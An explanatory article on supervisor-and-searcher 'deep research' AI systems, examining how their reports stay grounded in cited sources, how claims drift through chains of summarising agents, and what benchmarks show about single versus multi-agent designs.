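# Supervisor-and-searcher AI systems for research reports, and how well their reports are grounded in sources

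## What are these systems, and what does it mean for a report to be grounded?

Deep research is the common name for AI software that takes a question, searches for material on it, and returns a report of several pages with citations. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into planning the queries, gathering the evidence, keeping track of what has been found, and writing the answer. One language model can do all of this, but in many systems one model plans and delegates, several others search, and one writes.

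With either design, a report may cite a hundred pages that the reader hasn't opened, and the reader can't tell from its fluent prose whether those pages support it. A report is grounded when the sources the system retrieved support its claims, whether or not those claims are true.

### Agents, tools and the context window

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces the tokens that follow. It cannot open a web page, so developers wrap it in a program and instruct the model to write requests, known as tool calls, in a fixed format. The program recognises a tool call, runs the search, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research system to three tools. A search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list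 of titles, addresses and short snippets. A fetch tool takes an address and returns the text of the page. A stop command ends the work.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It picks a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it judges that it has enough material. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer sets the steps in advance. Agents suit problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, such as research. They cost more to run than workflows, and their errors can compound.

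Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The window has to hold the instructions, the question, the earlier tool calls and everything the tools returned. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes a very large window, of a million tokens, but the company still supplements it with a searchable store because a single session can run through hundreds of pages.

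Even with a large context window, models recall details less accurately as the window fills, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. This happens because every token can attend to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs, and because training texts are mostly shorter than a full window. The decline is gradual, but it is a strong reason to keep raw web pages out of the planning agent's context. An agent working on one sub-question may use tens of thousands of tokens and pass on a summary of one or two thousand.

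### From one search to many

The simpler way to connect a model with sources is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program fetches the passages that best match the user's question, places them in the context window, and has the model write an answer from them. Basic RAG searches once and then answers. This works for a question about the opening date of a bridge, which a single passage can answer, but works poorly for a question such as which countries' rent controls slowed down building, because a useful second search depends on what the first one found.

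Shi and colleagues contrast standard RAG, which follows a fixed path with a single step of reasoning, with deep-research systems, which set their own path over many steps, correct earlier moves and manage a memory of intermediate findings. The boundary is blurrier than this contrast suggests, because some RAG systems also decide for themselves when to search again. Researchers had already built such systems by 2024, when *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues) introduced STORM, the main academic forerunner of deep research.

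STORM writes encyclopaedia articles. It first collects the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related subjects, from which the model derives five points of view, and it adds a sixth that covers the basic facts. An event planner, for example, would ask different questions about an Olympic opening ceremony than a casual reader would. For each point of view, the model writes both the questions and the answers in an interview of up to five rounds. To answer each question, it turns the question into search queries, uses rules to discard untrustworthy sites, and draws on the remaining results. It then drafts an outline from its own knowledge, revises it using the interviews, and writes each section from the sources that best match the section's headings.

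With its interviews, STORM gathered about 100 different sources per article, compared with about 40 when the model had to write the same number of questions all at once, without seeing any answers. Code fixed the order of the stages, so STORM was closer to what Anthropic calls a workflow, and it had no supervisor to send it back for more research.

Commercial products followed within the year. Google launched Deep Research on 11 December 2024. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes a system that offers the user a plan to approve, searches and reads repeatedly for a few minutes, and delivers a report with links. OpenAI released a product of the same name on 2 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), a run takes 5 to 30 minutes and can draw on hundreds of online sources.

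Designs with distinct supervisor and searcher roles reached the public in the summer of 2025. In a post that the blogger Willison quotes, Anthropic described its Research feature as having one agent that plans and others that search in parallel. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) released code for a supervisor with research sub-agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. Open code helps researchers study grounding because it lets them store a trace, the record of everything the agents searched, read and wrote during one run, and follow a claim back through it.

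Builders of these systems use different names for the roles, and one difference can mislead readers. Hirsch and colleagues use "searcher" for a component that shortens retrieved pages and "researcher" for the agent that investigates a sub-question.

| Term used here | Job | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Plans, hands out sub-questions, judges when the findings suffice | Orchestrator (Hirsch and colleagues, Anthropic); lead agent (Anthropic); research supervisor (LangChain) |
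| Searcher | Takes one sub-question, searches, reads, returns a note | Researcher (Hirsch and colleagues); worker (Anthropic); sub-agent (LangChain, Anthropic) |
| Page summariser | Shortens retrieved pages before another agent reads them | Searcher (Hirsch and colleagues) |
| Writer | Composes the final report | Reporter, or the orchestrator itself (Hirsch and colleagues) |

These are roles, and one agent can fill two of them. In AI-Q the supervisor also writes the report, while MS-Agent has a separate writer that works one chapter at a time. A note is the condensed text, usually with citations, that a searcher returns instead of the pages it read.

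### Four things a citation can get right

Take an invented sentence from an invented report: "Port Ellery cut its bus waiting times by a fifth in 2023." A link follows it.

A model can make up a web address as easily as a sentence, so a link that looks right may lead nowhere. The most basic requirement is that the cited page exists, which a program can usually check in a moment.

Suppose it does exist, and turns out to be the town's ferry timetable. The page is real and has nothing to do with buses.

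Or suppose the link opens the transport office's own review of its bus service, which reports a fall of a fifth on two of the town's fourteen routes during a six-month trial. The page exists and is on topic, but it does not support the sentence, which is about the whole town. This is probably the failure a hurried reader is most likely to miss, because a quick click confirms that the page is about Port Ellery's buses and contains the figure.

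Finally, the review may contain exactly the claim in the sentence, for all fourteen routes, but the transport office may have got it wrong, for example by timing the buses during the school holidays. The sentence is then false even though its citation is correct. A sentence can also be true when its citation fails, as when waits did fall by a fifth across the town but the link is dead.

A sentence in a report is grounded when the page it cites supports it. A sentence is a fabrication if nothing the system retrieved supports it, and a misattribution if the cited page does not support it but another retrieved page does. Changing the citation can fix a misattribution but not a fabrication.

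STORM's articles include real examples of poor grounding. One, on LK-99, a material briefly thought to be a room-temperature superconductor in 2023, cites a guide to graphics settings for the video game Battlefield 2042. Another describes religion as the paramount aspect of life in Lahaina, Hawaii, throughout the town's history, but cites a page on Hawaiian religion that never mentions Lahaina. A third says the Crimean Bridge was "completed in June 2020", but according to the cited page, passenger trains were crossing it in December 2019 and it opened to freight trains on 30 June 2020.

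To find out how common such sentences were, Shao and colleagues had a small language model compare STORM's sentences with the passages cited for them. It found support for about 85 per cent. One of the researchers then checked the rejected sentences in ten articles by hand and found that some did have support, or that the software had split them in the wrong place. That would put the failure rate somewhat below 15 per cent, but the researcher did not check the sentences the model had accepted, and any it had wrongly accepted would raise the rate. Experienced Wikipedia editors also compared STORM with a simpler RAG system. They preferred STORM's article in 26 of 40 judgements but rated the two systems about equally on verifiability.

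Checking whether a report is grounded does not test whether its sources are right. OpenAI conceded at launch that its product could invent facts, draw wrong inferences, and have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour. Checking for support can catch an invented fact, but not a false rumour that the report repeats accurately and links to. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict the product's web searches to sites they trust, which should help with rumours but does not stop the model from misreading those sites.

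### How a claim drifts away from its source

A system can retrieve the right page and still misreport it, because the writer often works from text that other models have already rewritten. Hirsch and colleagues describe systems in which a page summariser shortens the web pages, a searcher turns the summaries into a note, and a writer turns the notes into prose, which the supervisor may then edit. They compare this to the children's game of telephone. In a post that Willison quotes, Anthropic's engineers write that "the essence of search is compression." The shortening is deliberate, because the supervisor's context window would otherwise soon fill up.

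The Port Ellery sentence could have come about like this. According to the page, waits fell by a fifth on two of fourteen routes during a six-month trial. The page summariser writes that waits fell by a fifth in a trial. The searcher then notes that the trial cut waits by a fifth, which turns a fall during the trial into an effect of it. The writer, which has five other towns to compare and no access to the page, produces "Port Ellery cut its bus waiting times by a fifth". Each version is a tolerable summary of the one before it, and only a comparison with the page reveals the errors. Citations can also be lost along the way. If the writer merges two notes into one sentence and keeps only one of the links, part of the sentence loses its support even when every word is accurate.

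Anthropic's engineers report the same problem from practice. They say aggressive summarising can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* adds that critical details often disappear after several handoffs through a supervisor. Neither observation is accompanied by measurements.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured how facts change in a chain simpler than a supervisor-and-searcher system. Small models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to a hundred times. One text described a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the car had suffered "up to" £50,000 of damage. After ten, the car's value had become a $50,000 fine imposed on a bus. After a hundred, a small car was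 receiving compensation for a collision with a rock and an explosion. Much of this drift occurred because Thai is difficult for a small model. On news articles, the same model lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Limiting randomness in the output and giving stricter instructions slowed the drift.

Stronger models drift as well. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second should undo the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merging it in date order. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted a quarter of the original content on average. The errors were few but severe, and were not marked in the documents.

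That quarter is not an estimate for research reports, because a claim is rewritten perhaps three or four times on its way into a report, and after four edits the same three models still scored between 89 and 94 out of 100. The tasks also differ, since an editor must preserve everything while a searcher is supposed to leave out most of the page. But errors carry forward in the same way in both, because each step works from the previous step's output and has no original to check it against.

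Some errors can occur without any chain. STORM's writer had the text of the retrieved sources in its context window but still reported the start of freight traffic as the completion of a bridge. The most common fault Shao and colleagues found in their hand check was improperly inferring a connection between separate pieces of information, which a model can do even with the full text of every source in its context window.

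## How does a supervisor divide the research, and does dividing it help?

A claim can change each time one agent passes it to another, so dividing the research helps only if the benefits outweigh this risk. Developers usually cite two benefits. Searchers working in parallel can read more in the same time, and each one's context window holds only pages on its own sub-question. The gains depend on how the supervisor splits the work and what it tells each searcher.

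### One request through Open Deep Research

LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, illustrates the design of Open Deep Research with a request to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety. The user asks about their philosophical frameworks, research priorities, and thinking on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Before research begins, a chat model reads the request and asks the user for more context if needed. LangChain included this step because users rarely say enough about what they want. A model then condenses the conversation into a research brief. This saves later agents from reading the whole conversation, which may be long, especially if the user has pasted in an earlier report as an example. The supervisor checks the findings against the brief, and the writer produces a report that answers it. If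 the brief misstates what the user wanted, the mistake can affect both the research and the report.

The supervisor reads the brief and decides whether it splits into independent sub-topics. This brief does, so the supervisor can start one searcher for each company. Its instructions include rules of thumb for when to use several searchers and when one is enough, since users don't want to wait ten minutes for the answer to a simple question.

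Each searcher receives a sub-topic and an instruction to focus on it and leave the rest of the brief to the supervisor. It can search the web or any other source the user has connected. Each searcher has its own context window, so the one researching Anthropic doesn't have access to the pages found by the one researching OpenAI.

By the time a searcher finishes, its context window contains scraped web pages, irrelevant sites and failed tool calls. The searcher therefore makes one more call to the model, which writes a detailed answer to the sub-question and cites the useful sources. The supervisor receives only this answer. LangChain found that without this step, long raw results tended to push the system past its context window limit.

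The supervisor then compares the notes with the brief. If the note on Google DeepMind covered research priorities but had little on philosophy, the supervisor could start another searcher on that point. It repeats this until it considers the findings sufficient, and then the writing begins. Comparing the notes with the brief can catch a missing topic, but it is much less likely to catch a misread page, because the supervisor sees only the note.

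LangChain also describes how a single agent handled the same request. The agent first sent three queries at once, one on each company's philosophical framework, and the search tool returned all the results in one long block. In the next round it searched for DeepMind and political philosophy, Anthropic and technical alignment, and OpenAI and recursive reward modelling, a proposal for using AI to help people evaluate other AI. The context window soon filled with material on all three companies, most of which didn't help the agent choose its next query about any one of them. This used extra tokens and time. The agent also ran fewer searches on each company before it stopped, which probably matters more for the report. LangChain says that single agents give worse answers to requests with several sub-topics, but it supports this with the worked example and not with published scores.

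### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic had described a similar design a month earlier in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (13 June 2025). A lead agent acts as supervisor. It first plans its approach and saves the plan to memory outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond the window's 200,000 tokens. Without the saved plan, a long run could leave the lead agent with findings but no record of how it meant to use them.

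The lead agent usually takes a quick look at the subject, then starts three to five searchers at once. Each searcher can use three or more tools in parallel. According to the passages Willison quotes, running searchers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex queries. Shi and colleagues add that the system works within an explicit budget for the number of agents, tool use and depth of reasoning.

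Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 searchers for a simple query, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, or let searchers distract one another with updates. The engineers responded mainly by rewriting the prompts. The lead agent now has to give every searcher an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. Because the searchers work in isolation, two with vaguely worded tasks could easily read the same pages while another part of the question goes unexamined. Anthropic also had an agent test a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks 40 per cent faster.

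Anthropic's system also has a separate citation agent, shown in the architecture diagram in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. After the research is finished, this agent goes through the findings and attributes claims to their sources. In LangChain's design, the searcher adds citations as it writes its note, while the pages are still in its context window.

A searcher's citations can be lost when the text is later rewritten. A citation agent starts from claims that other agents have already worded, so it might cite a page that resembles a claim instead of the page the claim came from. But because citations are its only job, it may notice when a claim has no source at all. Anthropic's post gives no error rate for this step.

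### Searchers that plan for themselves

The searchers in both of these systems are fairly simple agents. *DuMate-DeepResearch* (2026), from Baidu's cloud division, gives each searcher its own planner, so the supervisor decides what to investigate and each searcher decides how. The supervisor and the searchers each have one module that interprets the task, another that plans, and a third that carries out the plan. A searcher cannot start further agents, so the system never has more than two levels.

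The supervisor keeps its plan as a graph. Each node is a sub-task, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second task depends on the results of the first. The system can run a task only when all its prerequisites are complete, and it can run several such tasks in parallel. After each round the planner may add tasks, drop unpromising ones or change the dependencies between them, but it keeps the results of every finished task.

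One request in the paper is about how low-code platforms, which let people build software with little programming, affect traditional software development. The system first ran two broad searches, one on the market and one on whether the time saved outweighs the later cost of maintenance. The writer used the results to outline eight chapters. The planner then divided the main work into 14 more tasks: ten parallel searches, an extra search for opposing views, two steps to compare and combine the findings, and the report itself. The planner therefore had some evidence when it divided the main work, whereas LangChain's supervisor makes its first division from the brief alone.

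Each searcher can work on its own for up to ten rounds, while the supervisor is limited to fifteen. One searcher investigating hollow motor shafts for electric cars ran more than 40 queries in six rounds. It started with general descriptions, then moved on to manufacturing methods, particular companies such as BYD and Tesla, and finally technical standards. A searcher returns a list of sources with short summaries, along with its consolidated findings.

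The system checks for gaps more explicitly than LangChain's does. In a run on electric powertrains, the planner graded eleven completed searches, noted that one lacked data on certain vehicle makers, and scheduled a later search for the missing data. The system also writes a list of quality criteria and updates part of it after every round. The research stops when the list shows no remaining gaps.

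Baidu's engineers argue that the two levels keep a failed search from upsetting the whole plan. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they report no run in which the searchers lacked planners. Their system scored 58.0 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks on which a language model grades the reports, compared with 50.6 for a version of LangChain's system running on GPT-5. The two systems also differ in their search engines, planning and writing, so the gap doesn't measure what the inner planners contribute. The score fell by half a point when the engineers removed the quality criteria, and by 0.8 to 2.8 points when they gave the writing to other models.

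Prompts also complicate comparisons of this kind. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a system with a supervisor, several agents that read in parallel, an aggregator that turns their findings into short reports, and a writer. The system tried different combinations of prompts, and the results matched or beat prompts written by experts. If prompts matter this much, a design can do better in a comparison because its builders spent longer on the wording.

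Descriptions of OpenAI's and Google's products are much less detailed. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) classifies Google's product as a single agent, trained by reinforcement learning to plan and adapt its research. *DuMate-DeepResearch* likewise describes OpenAI's product as built around one central reasoning model. OpenAI does separate clarifying a request from researching it, at least for developers who use the product through its programming interface. *IntentRL* (2026) followed OpenAI's documentation and used GPT-4.1 to question the user before the research model began. The research model, a June 2025 version of o3, had tools for searching the web and running code. The Google agent used in the paper was from December 2025 and ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

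By July 2026, outsiders' descriptions of these systems had changed little. *SearchArt* (2026) describes OpenAI's product as a reasoning model that explores the web in several stages, and Google's as an agent that revises its research plan as it goes. None of these accounts mentions separate searchers with their own sub-questions, though the companies may well have changed their designs without outsiders knowing.

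### The division or the extra computation?

The best-known evidence for dividing the work comes from an internal test at Anthropic. A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as searchers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40 out of 100, the team would have scored about 76. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed.

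This task is close to ideal for a team, because looking up one company's board doesn't help with the next. The gain could come from extra computation, but not from stronger models, since the searchers ran on a weaker one. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. If those averages held on the internal test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the agent it beat.

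Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to spend enough tokens on the problem. It analysed scores on BrowseComp, a test in which agents have to find obscure facts on the web. Token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in scores, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's work. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the share to 95 per cent.

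Dividing the research can still help, because it lets a system use more computation. A single agent with a window of 200,000 tokens can't simply read four times as much, because the window fills up, but five searchers each have their own window. Whether division is the best way to use more computation depends on the alternatives, such as giving one agent a larger window or having it condense its notes and carry on. Anthropic's comparison shows that a team with a large amount of computation beats one agent with less, but it doesn't show how the agent would do with the same amount and a good way of using it.

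*DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of research agents on professional questions, also leaves open whether dividing the research helps. It compared LangChain's Open Deep Research with its own simpler set-up on 24 cases, using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for both. LangChain's system scored 11.7 percentage points higher overall and 16.8 points higher on depth. It also had a larger budget for exploring, which the paper lists among the possible reasons for the gain.

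### Cognition's objection

Some developers doubted that teams of agents were a good idea at all. Also in June 2025, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, its first principle is that agents should share full traces, not just individual messages. An agent that receives only a short description of its sub-task doesn't know what the other agents have decided or why, so it is liable to misinterpret the task.

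*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) recounts Yan's example of building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. Suppose one agent draws the background and another draws the bird. Each has to choose a style, scale and speed without seeing the other's choices, so the pieces may not fit together even if each is good. A single agent avoids this problem because all of its earlier decisions are in its context.

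LangChain accepted the argument for some tasks but not for others. Its engineers had run into the same trouble when an early version of their system wrote the sections of a report in parallel, and now use several agents only for the research. In their view, gathering information is easier to divide than producing something whose parts must fit together. Plushcap's summary of another LangChain post describes this as a difference between reading and writing, and notes that Cognition's and Anthropic's posts both emphasize context. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, also thought the conflict was smaller than it seemed, because Cognition's post proposes a separate model to compress the context for a long-running agent, which Kellogg counts as a multi-agent system.

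Cognition has since moved towards this position. Ten months after Yan's post, it announced that it had built a few specific multi-agent processes into Devin. According to How Founders Use AI's *AI agents* (2026), Cognition's revised rule allows extra agents to research or review, as long as only one agent writes.

The reply seems right but incomplete, because searchers make decisions too. In the comparison of the three AI companies, one searcher might count only technical research as safety work, while another includes lobbying and rules for users. Both notes could be accurate and correctly cited, but a table comparing them would still mislead. Detailed instructions reduce this risk, which is a good reason for Anthropic's lead agent to specify boundaries and a format. Cognition's remedy, sharing the full traces, would largely defeat the purpose of dividing the work in a research system, because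 it would fill every searcher's context window with the other searchers' pages.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn the worry about lost context into a theorem. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* everything that a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that the agents in a team pass on after reading *C*. Since the agents produce *M* from *C*, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does:

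I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It follows that the lowest error rate achievable from *C* is no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*, because anyone who has *C* can write the messages *M* from it and then do whatever a reader of *M* would have done.

The theorem compares the best possible use of *C* with the best possible use of *M*, but actual models don't make the best possible use of a long context. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that if a model in effect works from a degraded version of *C*, the inequality no longer guarantees that it will beat a reader of well-made messages. The theorem also takes *C* as given, which may matter more, because searchers in research systems collect their own context. Several searchers can collect more than a single agent would have read, so their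 messages can contain information that the single agent never had.

To test the argument, Tran and Kiela gave four models questions that require several facts in sequence. They set the same total cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, for a single agent and for five kinds of team. The team most like a supervisor with searchers had a planner that split the question, workers that solved the parts in parallel, and an aggregator. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent correct and this team 36.9 per cent. At 10,000 tokens, the gap was smaller, with averages of 42.6 and 39.9 per cent, and three of the other team designs scored within one percentage point of the single agent. Several teams clearly outperformed the single agent on average only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

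They then damaged the context in two ways. When they replaced 70 per cent of its tokens with random ones, a team that worked in sequence clearly beat the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead, though by less than before. Search results are more like those sentences than like random tokens, so the second result weakens the case for isolating each searcher's context, but only slightly, because the extra sentences add much less text than dozens of web pages would.

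The sequential team and the single agent also made different errors. On one set of questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team was right and the single agent wrong in 72 cases, and the reverse was true in 124. Where only the team was right, it had considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, and the correct answer appeared far more often in its reasoning. This fits LangChain's remark that a single agent stops searching too soon. Where only the single agent was right, the team had often drifted away from the question. In 23 of those 124 cases, the team had written down the correct answer but left it out of its final reply.

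None of the agents in the previous study could search. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents with tools, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. Their centralised team, in which an orchestrator directs the other agents and combines their results, is the supervisor-and-searcher arrangement. The table gives average success rates across the models.

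| Test | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
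| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The traces help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations, while a single agent worked through the same material in sequence and with little breadth. In Minecraft, making a wall takes three steps that depend on one another. The team of agents assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used its budget on messages.

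A research report resembles the financial tasks in that its sub-questions are often independent. But the most direct test of searching, BrowseComp-Plus, showed almost no benefit from a supervisor. A team without a supervisor, whose agents discussed their findings, did 9 per cent better than a single agent. Agents that worked separately and had their answers simply joined together did 35 per cent worse than a single agent. Together with Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, these results suggest that much of a team's usual advantage on hard searches comes from its larger budget.

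The budgets were not perfectly equal, however. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of iterations, but they also report that centralised teams had an overhead of 285 per cent compared with a single agent. Some of the large gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. The flat result on BrowseComp-Plus is harder to attribute to unequal budgets, because any extra computation there gave the team almost no improvement.

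They also found that adding agents tends to hurt when a single agent already solves more than about 45 per cent of a task's problems. This is a rough rule, because their statistical model explains only 37 per cent of the variation in results not used to fit it, although it correctly predicts the best design for 87 per cent of those cases. The models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest. If the rule still holds, a team will be worth using on fewer research tasks as single agents improve.

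### Answer quality and grounding

Kim and colleagues report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, the extra work caused by coordination failures. They do not count false or unsupported claims, so they do not measure grounding. Measured by failed tasks, a team's error rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

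None of these comparisons shows whether dividing the work changes the share of claims supported by their sources. Tran and Kiela compared short answers with known correct ones, and Kim and colleagues measured success at tasks. *DRBench Pro* scored how much of the expected content a report covered. Baidu's published DeepResearch Bench scores cover comprehensiveness, insight, readability and following instructions. Anthropic gave one overall figure for its internal test, with no separate result for citations.

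Better answers are not necessarily better grounded in sources. A team of agents might name every board member correctly but cite the wrong company's page for half of them, while a single agent might write a less detailed report in which every sentence is supported. Dividing the research could improve grounding or worsen it. A searcher that writes its note with only its own pages in the context window has fewer sources to mix up, but at least one more agent then handles the note before it reaches the reader and could introduce errors.

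## Who writes the report, and how much of the sources does the writer see?

The model that writes the report usually sees notes but not the web pages they came from, so it can't tell when a searcher has misread a page. Systems differ in how much of the original text the writer sees and in how often a model rewrites the report.

### One call over all the notes

In Open Deep Research, a single model call writes the entire report from the brief and all the searchers' notes. LangChain describes no editing step afterwards. Because the writer has every note, it can compare companies and use the same terms throughout. If two notes give different dates for the same policy, it can detect the conflict, but it doesn't have the source pages to check which date is right.

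deepset's *deep research agent*, a ready-made component for developers, follows the same pattern. With the default settings, the program cuts each page at 50,000 characters, and a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, summarises what remains with the question in mind. The searcher turns these summaries into notes, and the report model receives the notes and the brief. A sentence from a web page therefore goes through three rewritings, and a sentence near the end of a very long document may never reach a model at all.

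### Sections written in parallel

LangChain's early system wrote the sections in parallel. It was fast, but its reports were "disjoint". An agent that can't see the other sections may repeat or contradict them.

*WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same complaint about parallel writing and also criticizes systems, including STORM, that choose the sources for a section by matching them with its heading. A heading such as "Economic effects" matches a lot of text, much of which may be irrelevant to the point the section needs to make.

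LangChain had good reason to give up parallel writing, because the reports were disjointed. But neither LangChain nor Li and colleagues tested whether parallel writing produced more unsupported claims. It might produce fewer, because a writer with the material for only one section has fewer sources to mix up.

### Chapter by chapter from a store of evidence

WebWeaver, which Li and colleagues built at Alibaba, also gives its writer the material for only one section at a time, but it uses a single writer, which works through the sections in order. A planner does the research first. For each query, a model picks promising pages from the search results. Further model calls then write a short summary of each page for the planner and extract more detailed evidence, such as quotations and figures, which is stored under an identification number.

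The planner alternates between searching and revising an outline. Under each heading, it lists the ID numbers of the stored evidence that the section will need. In tests on DeepResearch Bench, it averaged about 16 rounds of searching, 112 saved pages and two outline revisions.

The writer then takes the first heading, fetches only the evidence listed under it, plans the section and writes it. The program replaces that evidence in the context window with a placeholder, and the writer moves on to the next heading. The writer can still consult the finished sections, which avoids the main problem with parallel writing. The finished reports averaged 26,000 tokens, about the length of a short thesis.

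WebWeaver's writer works closer to the sources than LangChain's does, because it reads extracts from the pages, while LangChain's writer reads a searcher's account of them. The WebWeaver paper says in one place that the store holds raw pages, but the 112 pages yielded 67,000 tokens of evidence, about 600 each, so the writer must work mostly from extracts. A model chose those extracts, and it could copy the fall in Port Ellery's waiting times but leave out the sentence saying that the trial covered only two routes.

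Li and colleagues compared the method with a writer that also worked in several steps but had the entire store in its context window. Fetching evidence section by section raised citation accuracy, the share of citations that a judging model found to be supported, from 86.7 to 93.4 per cent, which halved the share of failed citations. Scores for insight and readability also rose by 6 to 7 points out of 100. This is some of the best evidence that a writer does better when it sees less material at once, but it comes from one system running on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

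The choice of model made a much larger difference. With the same design, citation accuracy was 78 per cent for a large Qwen model, 66 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and 25 per cent for a small, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. OpenAI's product scored 75 per cent on the same test. Li and colleagues then trained the small model on about 3,000 planning runs and 3,000 writing runs by a stronger model, which raised the small model's accuracy to 86 per cent. A store of numbered evidence seems to help only when the writer can use the numbers properly.

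*Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (2026) describes a related system, ADORE, whose store links each claim to its evidence and restricts which evidence can be used in each section. These links make it easier to check systematically for missing evidence than it would be with a collection of notes.

### A draft revised throughout the research

The systems above write the report after the research is finished. The Google system in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead begins by writing a plan and a draft of the report, mainly from what the model learned in training. It then looks for gaps in the draft, searches, and revises, up to 20 times.

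Let *q* be the user's request, *P* the plan, *H* the questions and answers so far, and *R*ₜ the draft after round *t*. Each round has three steps:

*Q*ₜ = ask(*q*, *P*, *R*ₜ₋₁, *H*)

*A*ₜ = search(*Q*ₜ)

*R*ₜ = revise(*q*, *R*ₜ₋₁, *H*)

The system adds the new question and answer to *H* before the third step. In that step, the reviser receives the request, the old draft and the answers, but no source pages. At the end, another agent writes the final report, also from the accumulated answers and revisions.

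The system can generate several answers to one question, have a model score them for helpfulness and comprehensiveness, revise each one, and merge the results. Neither score specifically measures whether the wording still matches the source page.

The method seems to produce reports people would prefer. On 205 research requests, a judging model calibrated against human ratings compared the reports with those from OpenAI's product. The basic system won 39 per cent of the comparisons. This rose to 61 per cent with merged answers, and to 69 per cent when the running draft was added. Han and colleagues attribute the last gain partly to using findings early. After nine rounds, the version with the draft had already incorporated about half of the information in its final report.

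They did not measure whether citations supported the text. A sentence that the model wrote from memory in the first draft can stay in the report if no later question concerns it, and a reviser might attach a source that is on the same subject but does not support the claim.

### Three open systems

The systems Hirsch and colleagues examined combine these methods, and their traces show what material each writer had. The table lists the models used in those runs.

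| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Planner | GPT-5.2, as a separate agent | The supervisor | The supervisor's program, before the main loop |
| Page summariser | Tavily, a search service | GPT-5 nano | gpt-oss-20b |
| Searcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-20b |
| Writer | The supervisor | GPT-5 mini, then edits by the supervisor | The supervisor |
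| What the writer sees | Notes with source passages attached, the plan, a list of addresses | Evidence notes, searchers' syntheses, analyses | Searchers' answers, summaries of single pages, earlier drafts |

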